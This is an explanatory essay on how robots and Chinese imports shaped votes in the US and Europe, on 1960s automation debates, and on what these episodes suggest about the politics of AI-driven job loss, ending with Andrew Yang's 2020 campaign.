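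China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010 (Autor, Dorn and colleagues 2020, *Importing Political Polarization?*). The United States lost 6.3 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2010, over nine-tenths of them after 2000. In 2016 Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Donald Trump, on the right, both attacked trade deals, and Hillary Clinton had already turned against a new Pacific trade agreement that she had once praised. Trump promised tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. According to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen 2018), he "barely mentioned technology at all". Barack Obama warned of "the relentless pace of automation" in his farewell address, two months after the election.

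### Robots and local jobs

To test whether machines influenced these votes, economists divide the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and compare their local exposure. They calculate a zone's exposure by multiplying each industry's share of the zone's jobs by the national change in that industry, then adding up the results. This differs from an occupation's exposure, which is the share of its tasks that a technology could do.

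Suppose car makers nationwide add 10 robots per thousand workers and shops add none. A zone with a fifth of its jobs in car plants and the rest in shops scores 2, and a zone with a fiftieth in car plants scores 0.2. The scores rely on national robot figures because nobody has counted the robots in each zone.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used this method for 1990 to 2007, when American industry added about one robot per thousand workers. Because a local slump or a labor dispute might also lead firms to buy robots, they based the scores on how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. Compared with other zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.77 percent. Zones that later got many robots had followed a similar path to other zones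 between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining.

Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, where customers had less money to spend. A hairdresser in a car town could lose work because robots had replaced some of her customers at the factory, but she might never see the robots and would have little reason to blame them.

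Robots also make goods cheaper, which creates some jobs elsewhere. Allowing for that, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between the zones.

### Imports and votes

Autor, Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi measured how exposed places were to Chinese imports instead of robots. To separate China's growth from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries. They compared places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2016, the more exposed districts became about 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose about one percentage point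 more in the more exposed counties.

Both estimates fall a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Another team studied the presidential elections of 1992 to 2008 and found that imports seemed to hurt Republican candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that this study covered an earlier period and combined elections with and without a sitting president on the ballot.

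Import competition pushed electorates in opposite directions depending on their racial makeup. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were less than half of adults, more import competition made a liberal Democrat about 21 percentage points more likely to win, again at the expense of moderate Democrats. The researchers suggest that hard times make groups compete for public money and strengthen group loyalties, and they suspect that politicians took advantage of both.

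The most direct evidence linking lost jobs to trade policy is a 2015 study by Andrew Hall and James Feigenbaum. They found that members of Congress from districts hit by Chinese imports voted for more protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Hall later proposed the two-point unemployment threshold for AI.

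### Robots and the 2016 election

Carl Benedikt Frey, whose 2013 paper opened the debate over computers and jobs, studied with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen whether robots helped elect Trump. They scored each zone by the growth in robots from 2011 to 2015 and compared this with the change in the Republican vote from 2012 to 2016 across 3,108 counties.

Each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a rise of about 2 points in the Republican share. Part of that was because places with robots tend to be less educated and more rural. Controlling for such differences, and for local manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports, reduced the figure to 1.2 points. Comparing only counties within the same state reduced it to 0.5. The preferred estimate is 1.3 points. It also compares counties within states, but uses robot numbers predicted from each zone's industries in 1980, so that recent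 local troubles cannot distort the robot measure.

Frey and colleagues used that last figure to calculate how the closest states would have voted if fewer robots had arrived. The table gives Trump's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where Clinton would have won.

| State | Actual result | 10% less growth in robots | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
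| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Michigan, with its car plants, would have gone to Clinton with only slightly fewer robots. But she needed all three states to win, and Pennsylvania would have flipped only if almost none of the growth in robots had happened, and then by a few hundred votes. If the estimate were a few percent lower than 1.3, a difference far smaller than its margin of error, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania and the presidency. With the 0.5-point estimate, Clinton would have gained only Michigan and still lost.

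So the evidence that robots swung the election is much weaker than the evidence that places with more new robots moved somewhat toward Trump. Autor and colleagues similarly calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much since 2000. The two results are compatible because Trump won those states by a combined 77,744 votes, so almost anything that shifted the vote by a point could have changed the outcome.

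### The European comparison

Europe offers a useful check because its radical-right parties have often put protection from foreigners at the center of their platforms. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to robots raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7 percent.

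They also studied survey answers from about 100,000 individuals. They scored each person by how easily a machine could do the job that person would once have held, which they estimated from age, sex, education and the region's old pattern of employment. Scoring people by their current jobs would have missed anyone whom robots had already pushed into worse work or out of work. A typical increase in the score made someone 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, depending on how they rated the jobs.

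The score is partly based on education, and less educated people may favor such parties for reasons other than automation. When the researchers controlled for respondents' occupational class and basic values, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), adds that studies of whole regions can miss these patterns, because automation creates winners and losers in the same town.

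Left-wing parties offered to compensate workers who lost out, but they gained no votes from the spread of robots, and the mainstream left lost votes. This is good evidence that job loss to machines helps nationalists. It is less clear that people did not blame the machines, because some European nationalists also proposed taxing companies that install robots.

### What a map of votes cannot show

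The local studies don't measure what voters were thinking. A county with many new robots may have swung to Trump because laid-off welders blamed Mexico, because shopkeepers wanted any change at all, or because the local party had collapsed along with the union. Frey and colleagues doubt that many voters recognized the causes of their troubles. Surveys and experiments are better for finding out whom people blame.

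The method also measures only differences between counties, so it would have found no effect if robots had shifted the vote by the same amount in every county. And because the data cover counties rather than individual voters, the people who switched parties may not have been the ones who lost jobs.

The effects of trade and robots are also hard to separate, since both mostly hit factory towns. Robots went mainly to car plants, which have 38 percent of them, while Chinese goods competed more with furniture, clothing and electronics. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no strong link between the industries that bought robots and those that faced Chinese imports. But factory towns have much else in common, including weaker unions and younger people moving away, and statistical controls may not capture all of it.

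Standard methods can also make a result look more certain than it is, because they allow only for links between neighboring places. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart may vote alike for reasons the researcher has not measured, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, corrected for this in an earlier study by Colantone and Stanig of Chinese imports and European votes, and the result was no longer statistically significant. His manuscript was unfinished when he died, so his finding raises doubt about the earlier result but does not settle the question. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied a similar correction to their estimates of lost jobs and found little change. The evidence that robots reduced jobs is therefore firmer than the evidence that robots or imports changed votes.

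### Whether blaming trade was a mistake

People who say voters blamed foreigners for jobs lost to machines tend to overlook how many jobs trade destroyed. Someone in a North Carolina furniture town who blamed China for lost jobs in 2016 was mostly right. Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price estimated in 2016 that Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local shops. That is at least five times the 400,000 attributed to robots, although the periods and methods differ. In a closer comparison, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that Chinese imports lowered local employment about 2.5 times as much as robots did.

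The usual reply is that industrial robots are only a small part of automation. The official count of robots leaves out looms, cranes, software and other machines that do a single job or need an operator. Economists at Ball State University calculated in 2015 that rising productivity accounted for nearly 88 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, and trade for about 13 percent. Commentators quoted those figures widely after the 2016 election, but they are weak evidence. The economist Susan Houseman showed that much of the measured growth in factory productivity came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Productivity also rises when imports drive the least efficient plants out of business, so the effects of productivity and trade cannot be neatly separated.

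The case for blaming machines is stronger over a longer period. Manufacturing's share of employment has fallen since the 1950s, long before China became a major exporter. It has also fallen in Germany and Japan, although both exported more than they imported for most of that time. Trade seems to have caused most of the sudden losses after 2000, and machines much of the slow decline before. National candidates talked almost entirely about trade in both periods.

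One reason may be that the government could restrict imports. Laws from 1962 and 1974 let a president impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress, and Trump used both in 2018 against steel and Chinese goods. No similar law lets a president tax machines. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found in 2024 that those tariffs had not brought back jobs in the protected industries, but that people in the protected places became more likely to support Trump. Politicians can evidently gain from blaming imports even when tariffs don't restore jobs.

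### What this predicts for AI

If this view holds for AI, people and places that lose work will turn to candidates who promise protection from foreigners, and AI companies will face fairly little blame. The first prediction is plausible, but the second seems doubtful because AI lacks most of what made imports such an easy target.

Anger over lost factory jobs turned to trade because the competing goods were foreign, as when a shoe factory lost its orders to a competitor in China. Foreign machines were not enough, since most of the robots in American car plants came from Japanese and European makers and hardly any candidate mentioned it. When an American insurer buys American AI software and stops hiring claims clerks, there is no foreign competitor and no import to tax. The AI companies are also household names whose own executives predict large job losses, which few of the firms that installed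 robots ever did.

Firms that automate are also easier to tax. In remarks published by Bocconi University, Colantone points out that imports ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots are successful and could help pay for redistribution. This applies even more to AI, because its largest profits may go to companies that Congress can tax.

Anger over lost jobs can still find foreign targets. Companies have moved call centers and programming to India and the Philippines for decades, and in 2004 the Democratic presidential candidate, John Kerry, attacked "Benedict Arnold" companies that sent jobs overseas. A firm can replace staff with software and cheaper foreign workers at once, much as Amazon's checkout-free shops relied on people in India as well as software. In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, proposed a 25 percent tax on payments that American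 companies make for work outsourced abroad.

Skilled-worker visas are an even easier target, because they bring foreign competitors into the same office. The main one, the H-1B, lets private firms hire up to 85,000 new foreign workers a year. Many are programmers, whose work AI also does. As with tariffs, a president can restrict visas without waiting for Congress, and in September 2025 Trump issued a proclamation putting a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. That month Senators Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to ten large employers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asking why they sought foreign workers while laying off Americans.

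China is the remaining candidate for blame, since it has its own AI companies. But politicians mostly cite Chinese competition as a reason for American firms to build AI faster, which doesn't help a clerk whose job is at risk.

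## The case that AI will not follow the earlier pattern

People give five reasons for thinking the earlier episodes are a poor guide to AI. One is that voters may find it harder to blame foreigners for lost jobs when American companies make the software and those companies' executives predict the losses. The others are that AI reaches educated office workers, that output could boom while jobs disappear, that the technology improves much faster than older machines did, and that fear for jobs now mixes with disputes over data centers, children and catastrophic risk. Nearly all of these arguments have a precedent in the 1960s, though some of the precedents are weak.

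| Claim about AI | Closest precedent | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches educated office workers | 1960s warnings about clerks and managers | Partly new |
| Its makers predict large job losses | A machine maker's Senate testimony in 1963 | Not new |
| Output could boom while jobs vanish | *The Triple Revolution* of 1964; factory towns after 2000 | Partly new |
| It improves much faster | None on this scale | New |
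| Job fears mix with other disputes | Nuclear weapons, pollution and civil rights in the 1960s | Partly new |

### Office workers

In 1965 the economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines had transformed farms and factories and now threatened office work. Akst quotes his list of the clerical skills at risk: "the sorting, filing, checking, calculating, remembering, comparing, okaying skills". *Automation*, a Massachusetts Viewpoint broadcast apparently from the same period, discussed a computer that had cut a Veterans Administration clerical staff from 17,000 to 3,000, though the agency's workload may also have been falling. But the number of clerical workers nationwide kept growing until the 1980s, so that office was not typical.

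Anthropic uses data on how people use its Claude models to estimate which occupations AI can affect most. According to Hall's essay in Free Systems, computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers are the most exposed, while cooks, mechanics and bartenders have hardly any exposure. Five states account for about half of all Claude use but only 38 percent of the working-age population, so use per working-age person is about 1.6 times as high there as elsewhere. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, expects AI to weaken people with humanities degrees and strengthen those with vocational training.

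The list of occupations only partly supports the claim about educated workers. Employers do not usually require a degree for customer service or data entry, and data entry resembles the work Heilbroner described. Programmers are the newer case. The figures also cover only one company's product, which is especially popular with programmers.

Exposure may be a poor guide to which jobs disappear first. Hall cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who treat a job as a bundle of tasks and argue that larger bundles are harder to automate fully. Suppose an analyst's job has ten tasks, each with an 80 percent chance of being automated within five years. If these chances are independent, there is about an 11 percent chance that all ten will be automated. A warehouse sorter's job has two tasks, each with a 50 percent chance, so there is a 25 percent chance that both will be automated. The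 sorter's job is less exposed but more likely to disappear completely. Employers can still cut staff without automating whole jobs, if seven analysts with good software can do the work of ten.

By mid-2026 the losses had not shown up in the national figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with other workers. Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list. Hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs had slowed, however. Recent college graduates, who used to have lower unemployment than workers in general, now have slightly higher unemployment, but Hall points out that this reversal came in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's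 release.

If office workers lose jobs in large numbers, the politics could differ from those of the 1960s. At the end of 1965 only 1.4 percent of college graduates were unemployed, and about one adult in ten had a degree, compared with nearly four in ten today. The professors, journalists and officials who wrote about automation then were mostly worried about other people's jobs, whereas many of their successors do work that AI can do.

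### Manufacturers who warned about their own machines

In May 2025 Dario Amodei forecast that within one to five years AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He accused companies and government of "sugar-coating" what was coming. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

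Amodei has changed emphasis more than once since then. By May 2026 he was talking about AI making workers far more productive (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for a universal basic income and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. A month later McCrory, his head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

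Amodei's warning has a precedent. In 1963 John I. Snyder Jr. told a Senate committee that automation was eliminating 40,000 American jobs a week, or more than 2 million a year. Snyder ran U.S. Industries, which made the Transferobot, an assembly-line machine that could pick up, turn over, weld, rivet or glue parts. He argued that the government had to act because no company or group of companies could take responsibility for everyone the machines affected. Failure, he said, would hand the next generation "an invitation to disaster". The auto workers' union reported his testimony at length in its newspaper (UAW 1963).

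Snyder described several common assurances as myths, including the claim that building and maintaining the machines would create enough new jobs. If that took as many workers as the machines replaced, he said, "there would be no point in automating". His argument holds for the jobs of making and maintaining machines, but it leaves out the jobs created when lower prices lead customers to buy more. His doubt that displaced workers could easily retrain or move was better founded, since they were often older, unskilled and poorly paid. He also talked about "silent firings", his term for people who would have been hired if a machine had not taken the job. The slowdown in hiring young workers for jobs exposed to AI in 2026 raises much the same worry.

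Snyder's number was far too high. A few days earlier, a Labor Department expert had given an estimate about a tenth as large. Snyder probably multiplied employment by productivity growth, the same method that produced the 1.8 million figure a reporter put to Kennedy in 1962. About 68 million Americans had jobs, and 3 percent of that is just over 2 million. That same year, *Life* magazine photographed an automatic machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. The country's 180 Milwaukee-Matics could have eliminated 3,240 jobs, less than a tenth of the number Snyder said were being eliminated every week.

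By early 1965 reporters had grown skeptical. Robinson (1965) wrote in the *Detroit Free Press* article *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* that factories had added more than a million production workers in three years. He found that neither Snyder nor the labor secretary, Willard Wirtz, had reliable figures, though Wirtz was inclined to think that automation created more jobs than it destroyed. Daniel Bell, who had just joined the national commission on automation, told Robinson, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it."

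Snyder was also a member of that commission, as was Albert Hayes, the president of the machinists' union. The two had founded a private foundation on automation and employment. Snyder, a manufacturer who had publicly asked the government to step in, died on April 24, 1965, ten months before the commission reported. His seat went to Thomas Watson of IBM, who chose to stay out of the recommendations on computers.

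The main difference today is that the warnings come from the leading companies. Snyder's company, U.S. Industries, was never as important in its time as IBM, whose head kept out of the argument. Snyder was also describing the present, so others could check his figure at once, whereas Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030 and nobody can say yet that it is wrong. Both warnings also advertise what the speaker's company sells, which gives people some reason to discount them.

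### A boom without jobs

The Decoder quotes Amodei describing one possible future in which cancer is cured, "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". Hall calls this jobless prosperity. He thinks voters would be furious about missing out on a boom, rather than anxious about a slump, and might well stop the boom.

This future would require output per worker to grow about 14 percent a year, if hours and the size of the labor force did not change. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so about 96 of every 100 people in the labor force had work. Five years of 10 percent growth would make output 61 percent larger. If only 80 in 100 then had jobs, each worker would have to produce 93 percent more. *The Triple Revolution* expressed alarm at gains of a little over 3.5 percent a year.

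A milder scenario requires much less productivity growth. For unemployment to reach 10 percent after five years while the economy grew 3 percent a year, output per worker would have to rise only about 4.3 percent a year, not far above the rates of the early 1960s. In that period, however, spending grew even faster than productivity, and unemployment fell.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether extra spending would still create jobs for people. The 1966 commissioners thought it would, because there was always more work to do. Amodei made a version of the same argument when he sounded more hopeful in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill people's time. Suppose an accountant spends four hours of a forty-hour week on work that software cannot do. If software did everything else, the accountant could spend all forty hours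 on that work and serve ten times as many clients. No accountant would lose a job if there were ten times as many clients, but half would if there were only five times as many.

The argument fails if AI becomes a "general labor substitute" that learns to do the remaining 10 percent as well. A tax cut might then lead firms to buy more software without hiring anyone. Adjustment also takes time, as Lichtenberg notes, and Amodei has said repeatedly that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

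*The Triple Revolution*, published by the Ad Hoc Committee in 1964, made much the same forecast. Heilbroner, who signed that memorandum, also thought that people would eventually run out of things to want. When the economist Herbert Simon predicted that the average family would earn $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000, Heilbroner objected that demand had to have a ceiling, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that, given a little warning, people would think of reasonable ways to spend the money. Akst concludes that Simon was right about spending but too optimistic about incomes.

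The 1950s are a weak precedent. Unemployment increased while the economy grew, but output rose slowly, by 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, so faster growth was an obvious remedy.

The China shock, the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports after 2000, is a closer precedent. The national economy grew every year from 2002 to 2007 while towns that made furniture and clothing lost their main employers. Hall, who has studied the China shock, sees it as a much smaller example of jobless prosperity. Economists put the losses at 2 to 2.4 million jobs over twelve years. If AI raised unemployment to 10 to 20 percent, perhaps within five years, 10 to 27 million more people would be out of work than in June 2026, in a labor force of about 170 million. The political response to the China shock was also slow. A president who had made the job losses a central issue was elected fifteen years after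 China joined the World Trade Organization.

Hall thinks the best comparison is the Industrial Revolution, after which politics took most of a century to adjust, through the Chartist movement for the vote in Britain, labor unions, socialist parties and several revolutions. The comparison is a useful warning about how long political adjustment can take, but most of the people affected could not vote, so it offers little evidence about how Congress would behave.

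Jobless prosperity might not show up in the unemployment rate either, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Among American men aged 25 to 64, the share outside the labor force roughly tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, partly because more of them retired early. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists forecast unemployment of only 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050, even if AI advances rapidly. They disagreed widely about participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, putting it anywhere from about 45 to 65 percent by 2050, compared with about 62 percent now.

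### The speed of improvement

As of late 2026, AI agents can write software, browse the web, send email and make purchases with little supervision, working alone or in large teams. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

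No machine of the 1950s or 1960s improved like that, and most could do only one job. On the same newspaper page as Robinson's article, Henry Ford II said that every Ford stamping plant was less automated than when the company built it. Customers wanted so many models that the plants no longer had the long production runs automatic machinery needed. An AI agent can go from a tax form to a legal brief without anyone rebuilding it.

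Firms can also adopt AI more quickly. In the research for the 1966 report, it took between one and fifteen years for half the firms in an industry to copy a major innovation after its first commercial use. The commissioners pointed out that airlines were still flying the DC-3, a plane from the 1930s. A company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release, though reorganizing work around it may take much longer. McCrory's findings, from a time when agents were already good at programming, suggest that this reorganization is slow. He also thinks AI's abilities are still uneven, so people have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

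Forecasters have been wrong before about how quickly machines would take jobs. According to Robinson, some predicted in 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10 percent by 1965, but it was below 5 percent that year. They also worried that computers would displace the people who controlled "the machines that made other machines", a worry that loosely resembles the current idea that AI will improve itself. McCrory accepts that economic models allow for a runaway acceleration if AI automates innovation, but he does not expect one soon. AI's rate of improvement is the best reason to think it will be different, but there is still little sign that jobs are disappearing at a similar rate.

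### Data centers, children and catastrophe

In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, and on children's use of chatbots, according to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The last two issues give many people who do not expect to lose their jobs to AI a reason to oppose it. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

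In the 1960s, too, people had several worries about technology at once. *The Triple Revolution* dealt with nuclear weapons and civil rights as well as computers. In the introduction to the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, chairman Howard Bowen listed the fears that technology had raised. He put annihilation by "the bomb" first, and listed pollution, crowded cities and the loneliness of industrial life before unemployment.

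But these complaints had different targets. A mother who worried about nuclear fallout had no reason to be angry with the maker of the Transferobot. Today the same few companies build the data centers, run the chatbots and sell the software that may replace office workers. Opposition to these companies could bring together people who would not join a campaign about jobs alone.

Other concerns about AI could push jobs into the background. Hall collected three years of AI bills proposed by state legislators and found that they focused on immediate issues, especially child safety and schools. Most of the bills about work limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to hire and fire. He cites the writer Matthew Yglesias, who thinks that much of the opposition to data centers is the usual resistance to building anything nearby. If that is right, legislators could satisfy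 many of these opponents by moving a data center, without helping people who lose their jobs.

### What the companies propose

AI companies are writing policy recommendations about their own products, whereas Watson withdrew from recommendations about his. In October 2025 Anthropic published a policy paper that raised the possibility of taxes on computing, sovereign wealth funds, and an Automation Adjustment Assistance program modeled on the one for workers who lose jobs to trade. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help fund. Sam Altman, its chief executive, compared the package to "the Progressive Era and the New Deal".

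Nearly all of these ideas have been before Congress in some form.

| Company proposal | Earlier version | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week at full pay | Black's thirty-hour bill, 1933 | Passed the Senate, never became law |
| Tax on robots or computing | O'Mahoney's labor differential tax, 1940 | Never became law |
| Automation Adjustment Assistance | Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 | Helped no workers until 1969 |
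| Public wealth fund | Alaska's fund from oil revenue, 1976 | Still pays residents a yearly dividend |

The wealth fund suits jobless prosperity best because the government would own it on behalf of everyone, so people without jobs or shares would get some of the gains. The fund would also be worth the most if AI companies became very profitable.

A shorter week at full pay has the same weakness it had in 1933. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 raises the cost of an hour of labor by 25 percent, which gives employers another reason to buy OpenAI's software. A large enough robot tax would discourage them from buying it.

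### Why Hall expects the proposals to fail

In his Free Systems essay, Hall argues for three reasons that the companies cannot write the new social contract themselves. His historical argument is that Americans have won such bargains by fighting for them, as in the 1930s, and that British workers won their welfare state after a war that mobilized the whole country. He even says that no major modern American economic policy was in place before the disruption it was meant to address.

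Trade Adjustment Assistance is a partial exception. Kennedy offered it to the unions in 1962, before anyone had lost a job to the tariff cuts, and Congress passed it. But hardly anyone could get the aid until Congress loosened the rules in 1974, after imports had become a serious political issue. This history supports Hall's main point better than his sweeping statement of it.

He also argues that the proposals lack legitimacy, comparing them to a settlement offer made before negotiations start by the side that caused the harm and wants to keep its position. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that lasting institutions come from bargaining between groups that both have power, and people who may lose jobs to AI have hardly organized yet. Snyder's foundation had a smaller version of this problem, though he founded it with the president of a large union.

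Finally, Hall expects the public to demand more than it has been offered. Some Democrats already want rent control, state-run grocery stores and heavy taxes on wealth, even though most people have jobs. He thinks that after mass layoffs people would ask for bans on AI in whole industries, a worker veto over automation, much higher taxes than the companies have suggested, and action against the largest AI companies.

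This seems right about demands but less certain about laws. In 1933 the Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week, but in 1938 Congress settled for a much weaker law on hours. Modest proposals that look inadequate at the height of a crisis may look like reasonable compromises by the time Congress votes, especially if someone has already worked out the details.

Hall wants the companies to focus on measuring what AI does to jobs, and to commit now to sharing profits and compensating workers if unemployment rises by a set amount. A company that doubts its own forecasts could still sign, because it would pay nothing unless the losses happened. The measure would be hard to choose. Companies would have an interest in arguing that AI had not caused a given rise in unemployment, and a trigger based on the unemployment rate alone would miss people who had given up looking for work.

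## Does automation become a voting issue while unemployment is low?

The five views differ first on timing. If only mass unemployment brings reform, or if concern fades whenever jobs are plentiful, we would expect voters to give AI little weight while unemployment is near 4 percent. People who think AI will break the earlier pattern expect it to influence votes before many jobs are lost.

A voter can worry about AI without considering it when choosing a candidate. Pollsters call the importance voters give an issue its salience, which is separate from the side they take on it. Even a salient issue may change few votes if the parties hardly differ on it or the people who care most have already decided how to vote. Worry about machines has been common in good times and bad, so polls that measure only worry cannot settle whether automation becomes a voting issue while unemployment is low.

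### Unemployment in the four episodes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured unemployment with a monthly survey since the 1940s. The usual figures for earlier years are yearly estimates that the economist Stanley Lebergott reconstructed.

| Episode | At the start | Highest | When attention was greatest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–1941 | 4.2% (1928) | 24.9% (1933) | About 24% (winter of 1932–33) | 9.9% (1941) |
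| 1955–1966 | 4.3% (October 1955) | 7.1% (May 1961) | 5% to 7% (1961 to 1964) | About 4% (February 1966) |
| 2013–2020 | 7.2% (September 2013) | 7.2% (September 2013) | 3.7% (2019) | 3.5% (February 2020) |
| 2023 to the present | 3.4% (April 2023) | About 4.5% (late 2025) | Still open | 4.0% (November 2026) |

Lebergott counted people on federal work relief as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby argued in 1976 that they had jobs, and counting them as employed would lower the 1941 figure to about 6 percent. The dates when attention peaked are a matter of judgment, since nobody polled regularly on the subject.

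Attention to automation did not closely follow the unemployment rate. Three of the four episodes began with unemployment at 4.3 percent or lower. In the first two episodes, automation entered presidential politics only after unemployment had risen, and it dropped out once the rate was falling fast or had already fallen. In the third, attention grew while unemployment fell by half.

Automation did not return as an issue in later slumps, although unemployment reached 9.0 percent in 1975, 10.8 percent in 1982 and 10.0 percent in 2009. Unemployment seems to affect what Congress does more than whether automation becomes a voting issue. Congress passed two laws in response to automation, the 1962 training act and the 1964 act creating a commission, both when unemployment was between 5 and 6 percent. Two laws from one decade are a small sample, but Congress has passed nothing comparable when unemployment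 was near 4 percent.

### The forecast of 2013

The third episode is the best test, because nearly all of it took place during a long recovery. Frey and Osborne published their estimate in September 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those judgments, using nine features of each job, such as how much persuasion, originality or manual dexterity it needed. They used the algorithm to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of the 702 occupations in their data. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.

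The method assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same work. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead used the tasks that individual workers reported doing. Many people in occupations rated high-risk spent part of the day on things computers did badly, such as dealing with customers. They estimated 9 percent for the United States. Politicians and journalists often quoted the larger figure as if it were a forecast of unemployment.

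The Obama White House quoted both in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a report it published in December 2016, a month before leaving office. Unemployment was 4.7 percent. The president's economists calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of jobs paying more than $40. They recommended investing in AI, educating and training workers for new jobs, and strengthening unemployment insurance and other help for people between jobs. They wrote that much larger job losses than in the past would probably call for a more aggressive response, which they left for later policymakers to design.

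The Trump administration that followed saw no urgency. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, told Axios that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on his "radar screen". He later said he had meant robots like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, and that ordinary robotics had already arrived. In July 2018, with unemployment below 4 percent, Trump set up a National Council for the American Worker, with an order that cited automation and AI as reasons for more training. A president could evidently still respond to the issue with a council and a training drive without being hurt politically.

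In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of adults were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, although unemployment was a little over 4 percent.

### Andrew Yang's campaign

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, entered the Democratic presidential race in November 2017. He warned that automation had already eliminated factory jobs and would soon eliminate those of truck drivers, shop workers and call-center staff. His main proposal, the Freedom Dividend, would have paid every adult citizen $1,000 a month. He wanted to fund it partly with a 10 percent value-added tax, which firms pay at each stage of production, and partly by having people choose between the dividend and some existing benefits. With roughly 235 million adult citizens, the payments would have come to about $2.8 trillion a year before any savings, compared with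 a federal budget of about $4.4 trillion at the time.

Like Yang, Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, campaigned on automation. In September 2019 he proposed that large companies pay five years of payroll taxes up front for each worker they replaced through automation without offering an adequate new job. He left the race that month. His tax would have required officials to decide which layoffs automation had caused, which O'Mahoney's tax of 1940 did not.

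In September 2019 unemployment fell to 3.5 percent, the lowest since 1969. Andrew Yang was then polling at around 3 percent nationally and raising more money than several senators in the race. He stayed in longer than Kamala Harris, Cory Booker and several governors.

But Yang won few votes. In the Iowa caucuses on February 3, 2020, about 5 percent of participants chose him in the first round. Candidates who fell short of 15 percent in a precinct generally lost their supporters to others in the second round, and Yang finished with 1 percent. He won 2.8 percent in the New Hampshire primary on February 11 and withdrew that night.

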